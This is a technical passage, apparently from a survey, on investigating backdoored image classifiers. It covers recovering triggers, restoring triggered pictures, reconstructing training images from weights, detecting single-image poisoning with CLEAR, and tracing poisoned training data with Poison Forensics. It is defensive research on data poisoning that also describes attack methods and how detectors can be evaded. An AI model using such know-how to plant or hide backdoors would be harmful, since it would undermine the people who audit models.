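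A model can therefore learn a backdoor from less than half of the attacker's pattern. This makes recovering the whole pattern from a model's behaviour look difficult, although it doesn't prove that the original models ignored the other 60%. If part of the pattern barely affects the output, an investigator has to separate that part from the photograph some other way.

The size of the mask can also distinguish triggered pictures from clean ones. In tests with 12 attacks, three datasets and six network designs, the average AUROC was 96.45% on training pictures and 94.90% on test pictures. This means a triggered test picture had a smaller mask than a clean one about 95% of the time. The best older method, which looks for unusual frequencies in the picture, averaged 84.62% and 82.51%.

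You can compute the mask from one picture, but you need clean pictures to know whether it is unusually small. Huang and colleagues assumed the defender has 1% of the clean training set, or 500 pictures for CIFAR-10. They set the threshold at one standard deviation below the average mask size of those pictures. If mask sizes followed a bell curve, this threshold would flag about 16% of clean pictures, which is a lot for an investigator who has one suspicious picture. A stricter threshold would give fewer false alarms but miss more triggers.

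A small mask can also occur without an attack. Huang and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise gender in a collection of celebrity photographs, then looked at the 0.5% of pictures with the smallest masks. Blond hair and heavy makeup were far more common in these pictures than in the whole collection. The classifier had evidently learned from ordinary photographs to use these features as shortcuts for recognising gender.

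### Comparing the picture with another of the same class

Another way to find the trigger is to ask why the model treats the picture differently from others of its kind. Liu, Reiter and Gong (2024), in *Mudjacking*, start with a misclassified picture and a correctly classified reference picture from the same class, such as two trucks. Their method is for encoders, networks that turn pictures into features that other people use to build classifiers. The owner of an encoder may not have access to those classifiers, so the method compares features instead of labels:

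d = 1 − cos(h(x_b), h(x_r))

Here h is the encoder, x_b is the misclassified picture and x_r is the reference picture. The cosine is 1 if the two lists of features point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles, so d is larger when the encoder produces less similar features for the two trucks.

The method covers one small part of the misclassified picture at a time, recalculates d, and scores the part by how much d falls. Suppose d is 0.8 for a truck with a white square in the corner. If covering the square lowers d to 0.1, the square gets a score of 0.7. If covering a bit of road lowers d to 0.78, the road gets 0.02. A clustering algorithm then sorts the pixels into high-scoring and low-scoring groups, and the high-scoring group becomes the recovered trigger.

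Liu and colleagues use this trigger to repair the encoder. They add the trigger to clean pictures and retrain the encoder to produce the same features with it as without it. They also keep the features of clean pictures close to their old values and make the misclassified picture resemble the reference. The table shows the results for a white square of 10 by 10 pixels.

| | Clean accuracy | ASR | Accuracy on triggered images |
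|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 76.46% | 99.82% | 0.10% |
| Retraining on the two pictures alone | 69.61% | 40.57% | 32.50% |
| Mudjacking | 76.59% | 2.39% | 73.38% |

The recovered trigger clearly added something that the two pictures alone did not, and its quality also mattered. Covering parts of the picture revealed most of the white square, while two methods based on image gradients found only some of it and left the ASR at 11.88% and 13.56%.

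The reference can be synthetic. Liu and colleagues computed a picture from random noise so that its features were close to those of a real object of the right class, such as a truck, and the attack success rate after repair was 2.60%. This picture can show how the encoder should have represented the object, but it contains no information about what was under the trigger.

One triggered image can't show whether the trigger always appears in the same place. When the attacker had placed the trigger at random, a repair based on a fixed position left an attack success rate (ASR) of 41.43%. Putting the recovered trigger in random places during the repair lowered this to 3.50%. One image also can't show whether there are other triggers. An encoder with a blue and a red square as triggers still had an ASR of 38.42% after a repair based on only one of them. Adding a second image, with the other square,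 lowered the rate to 2.32%.

The method fails on faint triggers that cover the whole picture. When a trigger changed each pixel value by at most 0.01, the repair only lowered the ASR from 83.14% to 59.82%. When Liu and colleagues used the exact planted trigger, the same repair lowered it to 7.35%, so the problem was in recovering the trigger. Covering a small part of the picture probably removes too little of such a trigger to have much effect.

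The clustering algorithm always returns a group of high-scoring pixels, even if nobody has tampered with the picture and the model has made an ordinary mistake. When Liu and colleagues tried the repair on such mistakes, it still corrected them without reducing accuracy much. That helps the owner of the encoder, but it leaves an investigator with a "trigger" that nobody planted. A sensible next step would be to paste the pixels onto clean pictures, as SentiNet does.

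### Separating the trigger from several pictures

SentiNet, Februus, Cognitive Distillation and Mudjacking can all start from one triggered picture, with help from clean pictures or a generative model. They search for the pixels that matter to the model's output, but none of them solves the equation for a blended pixel value such as 0.59. BEAGLE (Cheng and colleagues) is designed to recover both the pattern and the photograph underneath. It normally uses ten triggered pictures, 100 clean ones and a GAN trained on similar pictures. The investigator must also know the target class and the correct labels of the triggered pictures.

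The method begins with a rough guess at the trigger and removes it from each triggered picture x', which leaves a noisy picture u. The GAN then produces a natural-looking picture c that resembles u. Removing c from x' gives a better estimate of the trigger, which in turn gives a better u. In this way each estimate helps to improve the other. The search minimises

ℓ(y_t, f(T(c))) + ℓ(y_t, f(T(v))) + ℓ(y, f(c)) + 100 · [D(u, c) + ‖x' − T(c)‖]

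where T puts the recovered trigger on a picture, v is one of the clean pictures, y is the correct label and ℓ is the loss. The model must give the target label y_t to both c and v when they carry the trigger, and the correct label to c when it doesn't. D measures how different two pictures look, using the features of another network. The last term requires the restored picture and the recovered trigger to add up to the picture the investigator started with.

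The early guesses tend to remove too much, which leaves dark, noisy pictures. Cheng and colleagues correct this by adjusting the brightness and contrast of u to match the clean pictures. This uses the same kind of information that was missing for the 0.59 pixel. If a pixel is darker on average in the triggered pictures than in the clean ones, the pattern is probably dark there.

For patches and blended patterns, T is the patch formula. For filters and warps, each new pixel value is a weighted sum of the old value and its eight neighbours, plus a constant. The weights can differ at every pixel, so a 32-by-32 colour picture has 30,720 numbers to find. A penalty keeps the weights of nearby pixels similar. This formula can describe a slight warp quite well, but it can't reproduce a sepia filter exactly because it never mixes red, green and blue.

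The investigator usually doesn't know what form the trigger takes, so BEAGLE tries each of four forms for a few steps and keeps the one with the highest attack success rate. On pictures warped by WaNet, the flexible transformation reached 97%. An ordinary patch, though the wrong form for this trigger, reached 84%, so an investigator who tried only patches might have accepted it.

### How close the recovered triggers are

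Across 30 combinations of attack and dataset, BEAGLE's triggers had an average attack success rate of 96%, compared with 45% for Februus. The model correctly classified all of BEAGLE's restored pictures and 38% of those from Februus. The 100% is partly to be expected, because BEAGLE searches for pictures that the model classifies correctly. Februus works from one picture at a time and was designed for patches, while most of these attacks altered the whole picture.

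Triggered pictures helped BEAGLE recover a corner patch on CIFAR-10 about five times as accurately as Neural Cleanse, which doesn't use them. Both methods found patterns with an ASR of 100%. Cheng and colleagues put the planted trigger and each recovered trigger on the same clean pictures and measured the distance between the results, which was 0.016 for BEAGLE and 0.082 for Neural Cleanse.

They also planted the same trigger in two models with different network designs, one for CIFAR-10 and one for traffic signs. For almost all of the ten attacks, a trigger recovered from one model worked well on the other. This is good evidence that BEAGLE recovers at least part of the planted trigger, since a pattern that only exploited a weakness of one model would be less likely to work on the other.

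Liu and colleagues say that BEAGLE's trigger recovery method can't be applied to their single picture. Cheng and colleagues tested it with as few as two triggered pictures. With two triggered pictures and 100 clean ones, the recovered triggers still had an ASR of 94% to 100% in all five attacks. But the restored pictures could be much worse with two triggered pictures than with ten. One of the attacks blends in a second image like a reflection in a window, which puts the triggered picture at a distance of 0.436 from the original. BEAGLE reduced the distance to 0.217 with ten triggered pictures, but with two it was 0.459, no better than before restoration.

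Recovery is less accurate with fewer clean pictures. With ten triggered and ten clean pictures, the ASR for the corner patch was still 100%, but the recovered trigger was about 14 times as far from the planted one as with 100 clean pictures. For WaNet, the ASR fell from 90% to 28%.

The method can tolerate some mistakes in the collection. When half of the ten pictures were ordinary misclassifications, the triggers still had an ASR of around 90%. Cheng and colleagues also gave BEAGLE a clean model and ten adversarially perturbed pictures, and it found a pattern with an ASR of 69.7%. A fairly high ASR is therefore weak evidence that the pictures share a planted trigger.

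### Using recovered triggers to check other models

A company that has analysed one attack may want to check its other models for similar backdoors, but their triggers may differ from the recovered one in shape, colour or position. BEAGLE therefore summarises several recovered triggers and uses the summary to guide a new search. In one example, the polygon triggers from 20 models averaged 1,317 pixels in size, and the new search penalised any pattern smaller than about 1,033 pixels or larger than about 1,600.

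Cheng and colleagues compared these searches with older scanners on 20 backdoored and 20 clean models for each kind of trigger. ABS has a separate setting for filters. The table shows the share of models each method classified correctly; guessing would score about 50%.

| Method | Patch, all classes | Patch, one source class | Nashville filter | Toaster filter | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 88% | 53% | 55% | 45% | 65% |
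| ABS, patch setting | 93% | 83% | 68% | 58% | 65% |
| ABS, filter setting | 80% | 58% | 90% | 60% | 55% |
| Recovered triggers, reused directly | 60% | 55% | 83% | 80% | 58% |
| BEAGLE's guided searches | 98% | 90% | 93% | 88% | 95% |

The guided searches did best in every column, but they had the advantage of using prior knowledge of the attack. For each kind of trigger, Cheng and colleagues had first analysed three other models with the same kind of backdoor.

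Without that advantage, the method did badly. Of 20 models with WaNet backdoors, a search based on patches found none and one based on filters found two, while a search based on WaNet itself found 18. (The table also lists 19 false alarms on 20 clean models for the WaNet search, but the stated accuracy of 93% implies only one, so the columns for false alarms and correctly cleared models are probably swapped.) Analysing one attack helps to find others of the same kind, but seems to give little protection against a new kind.

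The flexible transformation also makes false alarms more likely. On clean CIFAR-10 models, the patterns found by the WaNet search had an average ASR of 80%, compared with 94% on backdoored ones. The two groups could still be separated with 93% accuracy, but only with a well-chosen threshold.

### When the restored pixels are invented

Someone who only wants the right label for a triggered picture can try to purify it, which means removing the trigger without necessarily identifying it. One way is to add random noise to the whole picture and then use a diffusion model to remove the noise. The noise is meant to obscure the trigger but leave enough of the object for the diffusion model to redraw. This requires only one picture and no access to the classifier's weights.

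In Sun and Kolter's smoothing experiments, which used the same process, the nine-pixel trigger almost stopped working at a noise level of 0.50, but the classifier also became less accurate on clean pictures. Someone with one triggered picture doesn't know how much noise will be enough to remove the trigger, and too much may also remove the object.

The noise also affects pixels that the trigger did not change. At a noise level of 0.50, a pixel that was originally 0.6 is hard to distinguish from one that was 0.8, so the diffusion model estimates the original value from the neighbouring pixels and what it learned from other pictures. It can usually restore a large area of sky, but a small detail such as a number on a sign may change.

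BEAGLE has a similar problem because its GAN redraws the whole picture. The table shows how far some CIFAR-10 pictures were from their clean originals before and after restoration, based on differences in pixel values. A distance of 0 would mean a perfect match.

| Trigger | Before restoration | After Februus | After BEAGLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner patch | 0.040 | 0.082 | 0.030 |
| Blended noise | 0.183 | 0.220 | 0.196 |
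| Reflection | 0.436 | 0.441 | 0.212 |
| Instagram filter (Gotham) | 0.457 | 0.503 | 0.183 |
| Warp (WaNet) | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.116 |
| Average of all 30 tests | 0.202 | 0.245 | 0.155 |

BEAGLE recovered much of the original from images with the reflection and filter triggers, but its restoration of a warped image was twice as far from the original as the warped image itself. Februus moved images further from their originals on average, even when the new label was correct. For the corner patch, this is probably because Februus removed part of the original image along with the patch and had to make up a replacement.

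To invent as little as possible, an investigator can leave every pixel outside the trigger unchanged and guess only what the opaque parts cover. If an opaque patch covers grass, the guess may be close enough for most purposes. But if the trigger is a pair of sunglasses, a generative model will fill in eyes that suit the face, and nobody should use them to identify the person.

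## Can the poisoned training image be read out of the model's weights?

Researchers have recovered recognisable training images from the weights of small networks, but in the papers described in this section they did not try to recover a poisoned one. Even an ordinary training image is much harder to recover than a trigger. If an attacker puts the same white square on 75 photographs, the network learns the square from 75 pictures but each photograph underneath from only one.

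The network also has too few weights to store every training image. CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images have 3,072 values each, or 153.6 million in total, and ImageNet's have more than 150 billion. A typical ImageNet classifier has only tens of millions of weights, and all the images affect the same ones. Two training sets that differ in one image can therefore produce almost the same model.

### Weights as a sum over training images

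Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, found a situation in which the weights still reveal individual pictures. They relied on a theorem about networks that continue training long after they classify every training picture correctly. The weights keep growing, but their proportions settle. For two classes with labels y = 1 and y = −1, and a score s(x) that is positive for the first class, the weights θ then approximately satisfy

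θ = λ₁ · y₁ · ∇s(x₁) + … + λₙ · yₙ · ∇s(xₙ)

Here ∇s(x₁) lists the slope of the score with respect to each weight for training picture x₁. The coefficients λ are never negative. They are zero for every picture except those on the margin, which the network classifies correctly by the smallest amount, so only the pictures on the margin determine the weights.

The theorem assumes a ReLU network, in which each neuron outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and zero otherwise. The network can't have skip connections, which carry a layer's output past the next layer, and only its first layer can have added constants. The theorem also assumes training with the logarithmic loss and infinitely small steps.

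In a network with one hidden layer, the equation means that each neuron's weights are a weighted sum of the margin pictures that activate it. Different pictures activate different neurons, so the sums differ, and an investigator with enough of them may be able to work out the individual pictures.

Haim and colleagues trained a network with about 4.07 million weights on 500 CIFAR-10 images, which contain 500 × 3,072 = 1,536,000 pixel values. Each weight gives one equation, so there were more equations than unknown pixel values. For the full CIFAR-10 training set, this would require more than 153.6 million weights. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) cites a similar result for random feature models, in which training changes only the last layer. In these models, approximate reconstruction becomes theoretically possible when the number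 of weights grows in proportion to the number of pixel values in the training set.

### What the search recovered

To solve the equation, Haim and colleagues started with 1,000 pictures of random noise, half for each class. They used twice as many as the training set contained because an investigator would have only a rough idea of its size. They then changed the pictures and coefficients step by step to minimise

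‖θ − [λ₁ · y₁ · ∇s(x₁) + … + λₘ · yₘ · ∇s(xₘ)]‖²

with penalties for negative coefficients and for pixel values outside the possible range. They ran this search 100 times with different settings, which gave them 100,000 candidate pictures.

Some candidates remained noise, but dozens closely resembled real training pictures of animals and vehicles. The close matches were to pictures on the margin, as expected from the theorem. When Haim and colleagues instead changed the pixels to raise or lower the network's score, they got blurry pictures typical of a class. Trigger inversion also works by raising a class score, so it probably won't return a training photograph.

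Haim and colleagues found the good candidates by comparing them with the real training pictures, which an investigator wouldn't have. They also trained their networks in an unusual way, using the whole training set for every step, taking a million steps, and starting with extremely small weights in the first layer. They couldn't make the method work on convolutional networks, the standard kind for images, which apply the same small filters all over the picture.

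### More classes and larger networks

In *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction*, Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues (2023) extended the method to more than two classes. They counted a reconstruction as good if its structural similarity to a training picture was at least 0.4, on a scale where identical pictures score 1. From networks trained on 500 pictures, they obtained 101 good reconstructions with ten classes and 40 with two. This is probably because a network with more classes has more boundaries between them, so more pictures lie on the margin.

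Buzaglo and colleagues also found a method that doesn't need the unusual starting weights. Many training programs use weight decay, a small penalty on the size of the weights. When training has finished, the gradient of this penalty cancels the gradient of the loss, so the weights are again a weighted sum of gradients at the training pictures. This works for many kinds of loss and doesn't need the theorem about the margin. They used it to recover pictures from a small network with one convolutional layer.

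Large training sets remained a problem. When there were only ten training pictures, all of them were recovered, even from fairly narrow networks. With 500 pictures in two classes, at most 8% were recovered. The largest experiment used 5,000 pictures and a network with two layers of 10,000 neurons each. That network had about 131 million weights for 15.4 million pixel values, or more than eight equations per unknown. Buzaglo and colleagues still recovered only some of the pictures, and at lower quality, so having enough equations is evidently not sufficient. *ImpMIA* (2025) says that attacks of this kind still work only on training sets of up to a few thousand pictures and mostly on simple networks without convolutional layers.

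Transfer learning makes the problem smaller. A company might take a large public network, keep its weights fixed, and train a small classifier on its features. Oz, Yehudai and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstructing Training Data From Real-World Models Trained with Transfer Learning*, attacked classifiers built on CLIP and on DINO-ViT, another large image network. They searched for the features of the training pictures instead of the pixels, which let them work with high-resolution images. To pick out good reconstructions without the training set, they grouped thousands of candidates into clusters.

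It can be difficult to tell whether a reconstruction is real. *Securing Transfer-Learned Networks with Reverse Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) tested reconstruction from classifiers trained on 10 or 40 pictures and found a high false positive rate for those trained on 40. Some random outputs of the reconstruction network were close enough to a training picture to count as successes. A larger training set is more likely to contain a picture that resembles any given guess.

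### Different training sets, same weights

A two-pixel classifier shows how several training sets can produce the same weights. Let its score be s = a + b, and suppose someone has subtracted the average picture from the training set, so pixel values can be negative. For a linear score like this one, the gradient with respect to the weights is the picture itself. All three of these training sets satisfy the equation exactly:

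```
target pictures                    other picture    weights
(0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8)          (−1, −1)         (1, 1)
(0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9)          (−1, −1)         (1, 1)
(0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5)          (−1, −1)         (1, 1)
```

Each target picture has a score of 1 and is on the margin, with a coefficient of 1. The other picture has a score of −2, so it is off the margin and has no influence on the weights. The weights determine the sum of the two target pictures, (1, 1), but not how each pixel's total is split between them, so no search could find the split from the weights alone.

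*No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky et al., 2025) proves that the same thing happens in ReLU networks. If two training pictures have the same label and activate the same neurons, a single picture between them can replace both without changing the weights. A single picture can also be split into two if both keep its label and activate the same neurons.

Refael and colleagues showed that, for networks with one hidden layer, these alternative pictures can be as far from the real ones as you like, provided the training pictures don't vary in every possible direction. A set of 500 pictures with 3,072 values each always meets this condition, since it can vary in at most 500 directions.

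Many of the alternatives would have impossible pixel values, such as a corner pixel far darker than black. An investigator who knows the range of pixel values can rule these out. To test how much this knowledge matters, Refael and colleagues shifted all the pixel values in a CIFAR-10 training set before training, then searched without allowing for the shift. With a shift of 0.5, the search recovered only vague features of a few pictures, and with a shift of 5 it failed completely. Many results looked like averages of several training pictures.

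Refael and colleagues suggest keeping such a shift secret to protect training data. But anyone who prepares pictures for the model would normally know the shift, so secrecy would hinder an investigator less than an outsider. Refael and colleagues also conclude that longer training makes reconstruction harder, whereas Haim and colleagues found that it improved their reconstructions. Both may be right, because Haim and colleagues' search used the correct range of pixel values from the start.

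*Data Reconstruction* (2026) still describes the theory as incomplete, and says the search isn't guaranteed to find the true pictures when little else is known about them. *On Reconstructing Training Data From Bayesian Posteriors and Trained Models* (2025) has the more modest goal of approximating the training set as a whole. If the training set contains cats and dogs, realistic pictures of other cats and dogs count as partial success. This may be enough to violate someone's privacy, but it wouldn't help find a poisoned picture, which matters because it differs from the rest.

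### Knowing every training image but one

Recovering a training image is much easier for an investigator who already has most of the training set. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) assumes an "informed adversary" who has the model's weights, knows how it was trained, and has every training image except one.

For a linear model, the missing picture follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose someone trained a two-pixel classifier on four pictures by minimising the squared error, with label 1 for the target class and 0 for everything else. The resulting score is s = 0.5a + 0.5b − 0.25. The investigator has three of the pictures:

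```
picture      a    b    label    score    error (score − label)
1            0    0    0        −0.25    −0.25
2            1    0    0         0.25     0.25
3            0    1    0         0.25     0.25
4            ?    ?    ?         ?        ?
```

At the end of training, the loss has zero slope with respect to every weight. For the constant, this means the four errors add to zero. The known errors add to 0.25, so the error on the missing picture is −0.25. For the weight of pixel a, the errors multiplied by a must also add to zero. The known pictures contribute 0.25, so a must be 1 in the missing picture, and the same calculation gives b = 1. The missing picture's score is therefore 0.75, and its label is 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. The picture is completely white and has the target label.

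Balle and colleagues proved that this works for linear, ridge and logistic regression models that include a constant term, if training reaches a unique optimum. The model doesn't have to overfit, and the investigator needs no other information about the missing picture.

The calculation no longer works if several pictures are missing. If an attacker added 75 poisoned pictures to a logistic regression model's training data and gave them all the target label, the calculation would return a weighted average of the 75. A white square in the same place on all of them would stay white while the photographs around it blurred together, so the investigator would recover the trigger but none of the poisoned pictures.

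Neural networks have no such formula, so Balle and colleagues trained a second network to reconstruct the missing picture. They first trained thousands of models, each on the known pictures plus one substitute for the missing picture. They then trained the second network to reconstruct each substitute from the corresponding model's weights, and gave it the weights of the real model. They needed about 8,000 models for MNIST and 10,000 for CIFAR-10 before the reconstructions were closer to the missing picture than any picture the investigator already had.

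The table shows the average squared difference per pixel between the reconstruction and the missing picture. Balle and colleagues counted an attack as successful if its value was lower than the one in the first row.

| Setting | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Closest picture the investigator already has | 0.0232 | 0.0291 |
| Standard attack | 0.0089 | 0.0049 |
| Model's outputs only, no weights | 0.0110 | 0.0198 |
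| Model with ReLU neurons | 0.0182 | 0.0324 |
| Unknown starting weights | 0.0695 | 0.0931 |

The attack still worked on CIFAR-10 when the investigator knew 50,000 other training pictures, so a large training set doesn't by itself prevent one picture from being recovered. It also worked when the investigator could query the real model and see its outputs. *Querying Kernel Methods Suffices for Reconstructing their Training Data* (2025) also reconstructs training pictures from queries, but for kernel methods, which classify a new picture by its similarity to the training pictures.

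But the attack failed when Balle and colleagues didn't know the model's random starting weights. On MNIST, even five million models with varied starting weights didn't help. An investigator would know the starting weights of a model built from a public one, but usually not those of a model trained from scratch. The tested models were also very small. The CIFAR-10 model had 55,000 weights and was right about 40% of the time, and the network that attacked it had 226 million weights.

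Balle and colleagues stopped the attack on MNIST with very little loss of accuracy by training with differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit the influence of any single picture. This would presumably hide a single poisoned picture as well as it hides a private one.

The Poison Frogs attack is fairly close to the linear case, because Shafahi and colleagues retrained only the last layer and added only one poisoned picture. If training had reached a unique optimum, an investigator with the clean pictures could in principle calculate the poisoned picture's features. But these features are almost the same as those of the targeted fish, so a picture reconstructed from them might show the fish. That would reveal the attacker's target but not the picture the attacker added.

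### Would a poisoned image be easier to recover?

This may be possible, because Buzaglo and colleagues found that pictures with a high loss were easier to reconstruct, and a mislabeled picture is hard for the network to learn. If a single picture of a car has the label "cat" and no trigger, nothing else in the training set helps the network give it that label. The picture is therefore likely to be on the margin, where it affects the weights.

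A trigger may make a poisoned image harder to recover from the weights. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry found that the patch keeps the loss on clean-label poisoned images low. Such images are probably far from the margin, so reconstruction methods that rely on images at the margin would miss them.

Poisoned pictures with the same trigger may also be hard to separate from each other. Refael and colleagues showed that the search can merge pictures if they have the same label and activate the same neurons. The result would show the trigger on a mixture of photographs, much like the average from the linear model.

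Faint changes would be difficult to see even in a good reconstruction. The standard attack by Balle and colleagues reconstructed CIFAR-10 images with an average squared error of 0.0049, or a typical error of about 0.07 per pixel value. A trigger that changes each value by 3/255 is only a sixth of that size. An investigator might recover a recognisable bird and still be unable to tell whether anyone had altered the image.

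The size of the training set is probably the biggest obstacle. Backdoor researchers often use all 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10 and commonly train convolutional networks with skip connections on randomly flipped and cropped pictures. Buzaglo and colleagues used at most 5,000 pictures, without skip connections or random changes. An experiment on a poisoned training set of 500 pictures seems feasible, but success there wouldn't show that the method works on the models people usually want to check.

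### Backdoors aimed at one image

Backdoors aimed at one particular picture, like the one in Poison Frogs, have no trigger to search for. *CLEAR*, a method Zhu, Ning and colleagues presented at ICCV in 2021, instead looks for the effect of such an attack on the boundary between classes. If the model classifies one particular car as a cat but still classifies similar cars correctly, the boundary must bend around that car, leaving a small "cat" region surrounded by cars in the network's feature space.

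To find a pocket, CLEAR starts with the features of five clean pictures from one class, chosen from the 50 that the model classifies most confidently. It then moves these five points, a₁ to a₅, to minimise

average of ℓ(car, g(aᵢ)) + ℓ(cat, g(c)) + α · average of ‖aᵢ − c‖²

where c is the average of the five points, g is the part of the network that comes after the features, and ℓ is the loss. The first term keeps the five points in the class "car", the second makes their average a "cat", and the third keeps the points close together. If the search succeeds, it has found a "cat" in the middle of five nearby cars.

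If only a linear layer followed the features, averaging the features of five images classified as cars would always give a result classified as a car. For networks with a single fully connected layer, CLEAR therefore takes the features from before the last block of convolutional layers.

The search has to cover every pair of classes and try up to ten sets of starting points for each pair. A set takes less than a second, so a ten-class model takes at most 15 minutes. A 1,000-class model has 999,000 pairs and could take almost four months at that speed.

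CLEAR reports a backdoor if more than half of the searches find a pocket. Zhu and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 and on pictures of cars from many angles. When the attacker had retrained only the last layer, CLEAR detected between 93.8% and 100% of the backdoored models, depending on the attack. Neural Cleanse, ABS and two other methods designed to find triggers detected none of them. Neural Cleanse still produced patterns, but they looked like those it finds in clean models.

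Zhu and colleagues then retrained each model on a few clean pictures and the points they had found, with the correct labels. The table shows the results for models in which the attacker had retrained every layer. The last two columns give the share of models that still misclassified the attacker's chosen picture or object.

| Attack | Detected by CLEAR | Still wrong after repair with CLEAR | Still wrong after retraining on clean pictures alone |
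|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label on the chosen picture | 90.0% | 40.0% | 100% |
| Feature collision | 90.0% | 5.0% | 20.0% |
| Convex polytope (poisoned pictures surround the chosen one in the features) | 95.7% | 7.1% | 45.7% |
| Bullseye polytope, one picture | 95.7% | 8.6% | 48.6% |
| Bullseye polytope, one object from several angles | 87.1% | 15.7% | 92.8% |

The repairs suggest that the pockets are related to the attack, because repairing with clean pictures alone worked much less well. The detection rates are harder to interpret, since Zhu and colleagues don't give a false alarm rate for clean models alongside them. The search can move its points freely through the features, so it might also find pockets that nobody planted, just as a search over pixels finds adversarial perturbations. CLEAR also did worse on larger pictures. On ten ImageNet classes, it detected only 60% of the models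 trained on a wrongly labelled picture when the attacker had retrained every layer.

When CLEAR succeeds, it returns a list of features. In an example that Zhu and colleagues plotted, these features were closer to those of the attacker's chosen picture than the features of any clean picture of the same class were. For the attack with a wrong label, the chosen picture is also the poisoned training image, so an investigator would have that image's approximate features. They would still need to turn those features into a picture, which Zhu and colleagues don't attempt.

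## Can one misclassified image lead back to the poisoned training data?

If the model's owner kept the training set, the poisoned images are still in it and don't have to be reconstructed from the weights. But the owner has to find them, and there may be only 75 among 50,000. Looking through the images doesn't help much against clean-label poisoning. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the poisoned images with unchanged labels.

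A misclassified image narrows the search, because the owner can look for the training pictures that caused that particular mistake.

### Discarding the innocent pictures

*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) starts with the whole training set and repeatedly discards groups of images that had nothing to do with the mistake. The method needs the misclassified image x, the wrong label y the model gave it, the model, and all of its training data.

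The method first computes a gradient for each training picture with respect to the last layer's weights. The loss measures how far the model is from giving every class the same probability, so the gradient shows how the weights would change if the picture's effect on the model were removed. A clustering algorithm then sorts the pictures into two groups with similar gradients. Poisoned pictures tend to fall in the same group because training on them changes the model in the same way.

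Next, Shan and colleagues make the model forget one of the groups. They train it a little further to give equal probabilities for the pictures in that group and the usual answers for all the others, which is much quicker than training a new model. If f is the original model and f₋ the one that has forgotten the group, the group is innocent when

ℓ(y, f₋(x)) ≤ ℓ(y, f(x))

where ℓ is the loss for the wrong label. Forgetting clean pictures leaves the poisoned ones with a larger share of the training data, so the model should become more confident in its mistake. In a CIFAR-10 model with a BadNets backdoor, the loss was 0.09 at first, 0.02 after the model forgot an innocent group, and 6.91 after it forgot a poisoned one. The corresponding probabilities of the wrong label are about 91%, 98% and 0.1%.

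The method discards the innocent group, splits the remaining images in two, and repeats until it can't discard any more. This took about three rounds for BadNets on CIFAR-10 and about eleven for the bullseye polytope attack, whose poisoned images are much closer to the clean ones.

In the table, precision is the share of flagged images that were poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned images that the method flagged. Each row is an average over 1,000 misclassified images.

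| Attack | Training set | Precision | Recall | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 98.9% | 11 |
| BadNets | ImageNet | 99.1% | 99.1% | 143 |
| Trojan (patch computed to be effective) | 2.6 million faces | 99.8% | 99.9% | 209 |
| Real eyeglasses | 762 faces | 99.5% | 97.1% | 2 |
| Bullseye polytope | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 96.8% | 19 |
| Bullseye polytope | ImageNet | 99.3% | 97.4% | 202 |
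| Witches' Brew | CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 96.8% | 21 |
| Witches' Brew | ImageNet | 99.1% | 97.9% | 194 |

The method did about as well on a backdoored malware detector. These are very good results, but the attacks in the first four rows poisoned 10% of the training set, far more than an attacker needs. On ImageNet that is about 128,000 pictures, and a precision of 99.1% means the method also flagged over 1,000 clean ones. Those errors could matter if the owner wants to accuse whoever supplied the flagged pictures.

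The poisoned pictures that the method missed seem to matter less to the attack. When Shan and colleagues repeated the eyeglasses attack without them, the attack success rate fell by 0.08%. Leaving out the same number of random poisoned pictures lowered it by 1.02%.

The method can also help determine whether an unexplained mistake comes from poisoning. An ordinary mistake depends on the whole training set, so making the model forget either group should affect it, and the search stops in the first round because neither group can be ruled out. Shan and colleagues tested this on 2,000 adversarially perturbed inputs and 500 ordinary mistakes, and the method attributed none of them to poisoning. They warn that an attacker might craft a misclassified image to implicate an innocent supplier, but they didn't test this.

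An attacker can try to hide poisoned images by moving their gradients closer to those of clean images. In tests on the Trojan attack, this lowered precision from 99.5% to 95.9%, but it also lowered the attack success rate from 99.5% to 28.3%.

### The influence of a single picture

Influence estimation tries to measure how much the model's output on one image would change if a given training image had been left out. In a two-pixel example, the model's score is s = w₁a + w₂b, where pixel a is white in cats and pixel b is the trigger. The training set contains clean cats (1, 0) with label 1, clean dogs (0, 0) with label 0, and one poisoned dog (0, 1) with label 1. Training minimises the sum of squared errors plus w₁² + w₂².

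Only the poisoned dog has a white pixel b, so training sets w₂ to the value that minimises (w₂ − 1)² + w₂², which is 0.5. A new dog with the trigger then scores 0.5. Without the poisoned dog in the training set, it would score 0, so the poisoned dog's influence on this image is 0.5. Removing one of the cats instead would not change the score, so each cat's influence is 0.

With 75 identical poisoned dog pictures, w₂ is 75/76, or 0.9868. Removing one lowers it only to 74/75, or 0.9867, while removing all 75 lowers it to 0. This is why Shan and colleagues work with groups. When they used a standard influence estimate to find BadNets pictures in CIFAR-10, precision and recall were below 69%. On ImageNet, the calculation hadn't finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

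Measuring each training picture's influence by retraining the network without it would take far too long, so most methods estimate influence from gradients. TracIn, for example, adds up how much each training picture lowered the loss on the misclassified image during training. A training step on one picture lowers the loss on another by roughly the step size times the dot product of their gradients.

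At the start of training, both weights in the two-pixel model are 0. The gradient of the squared error is (0, −2) for a poisoned dog, and it is the same for the new triggered dog if we use the label the attacker wants. The dot product of these two gradients is 0 × 0 + (−2) × (−2) = 4, so a training step of size 0.1 on the poisoned dog should lower the loss on the new dog by about 0.4. The actual drop is 0.36, from 1 to 0.64. A clean cat has the gradient (−2, 0), and its dot product with (0, −2) is 0.

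### Renormalisation

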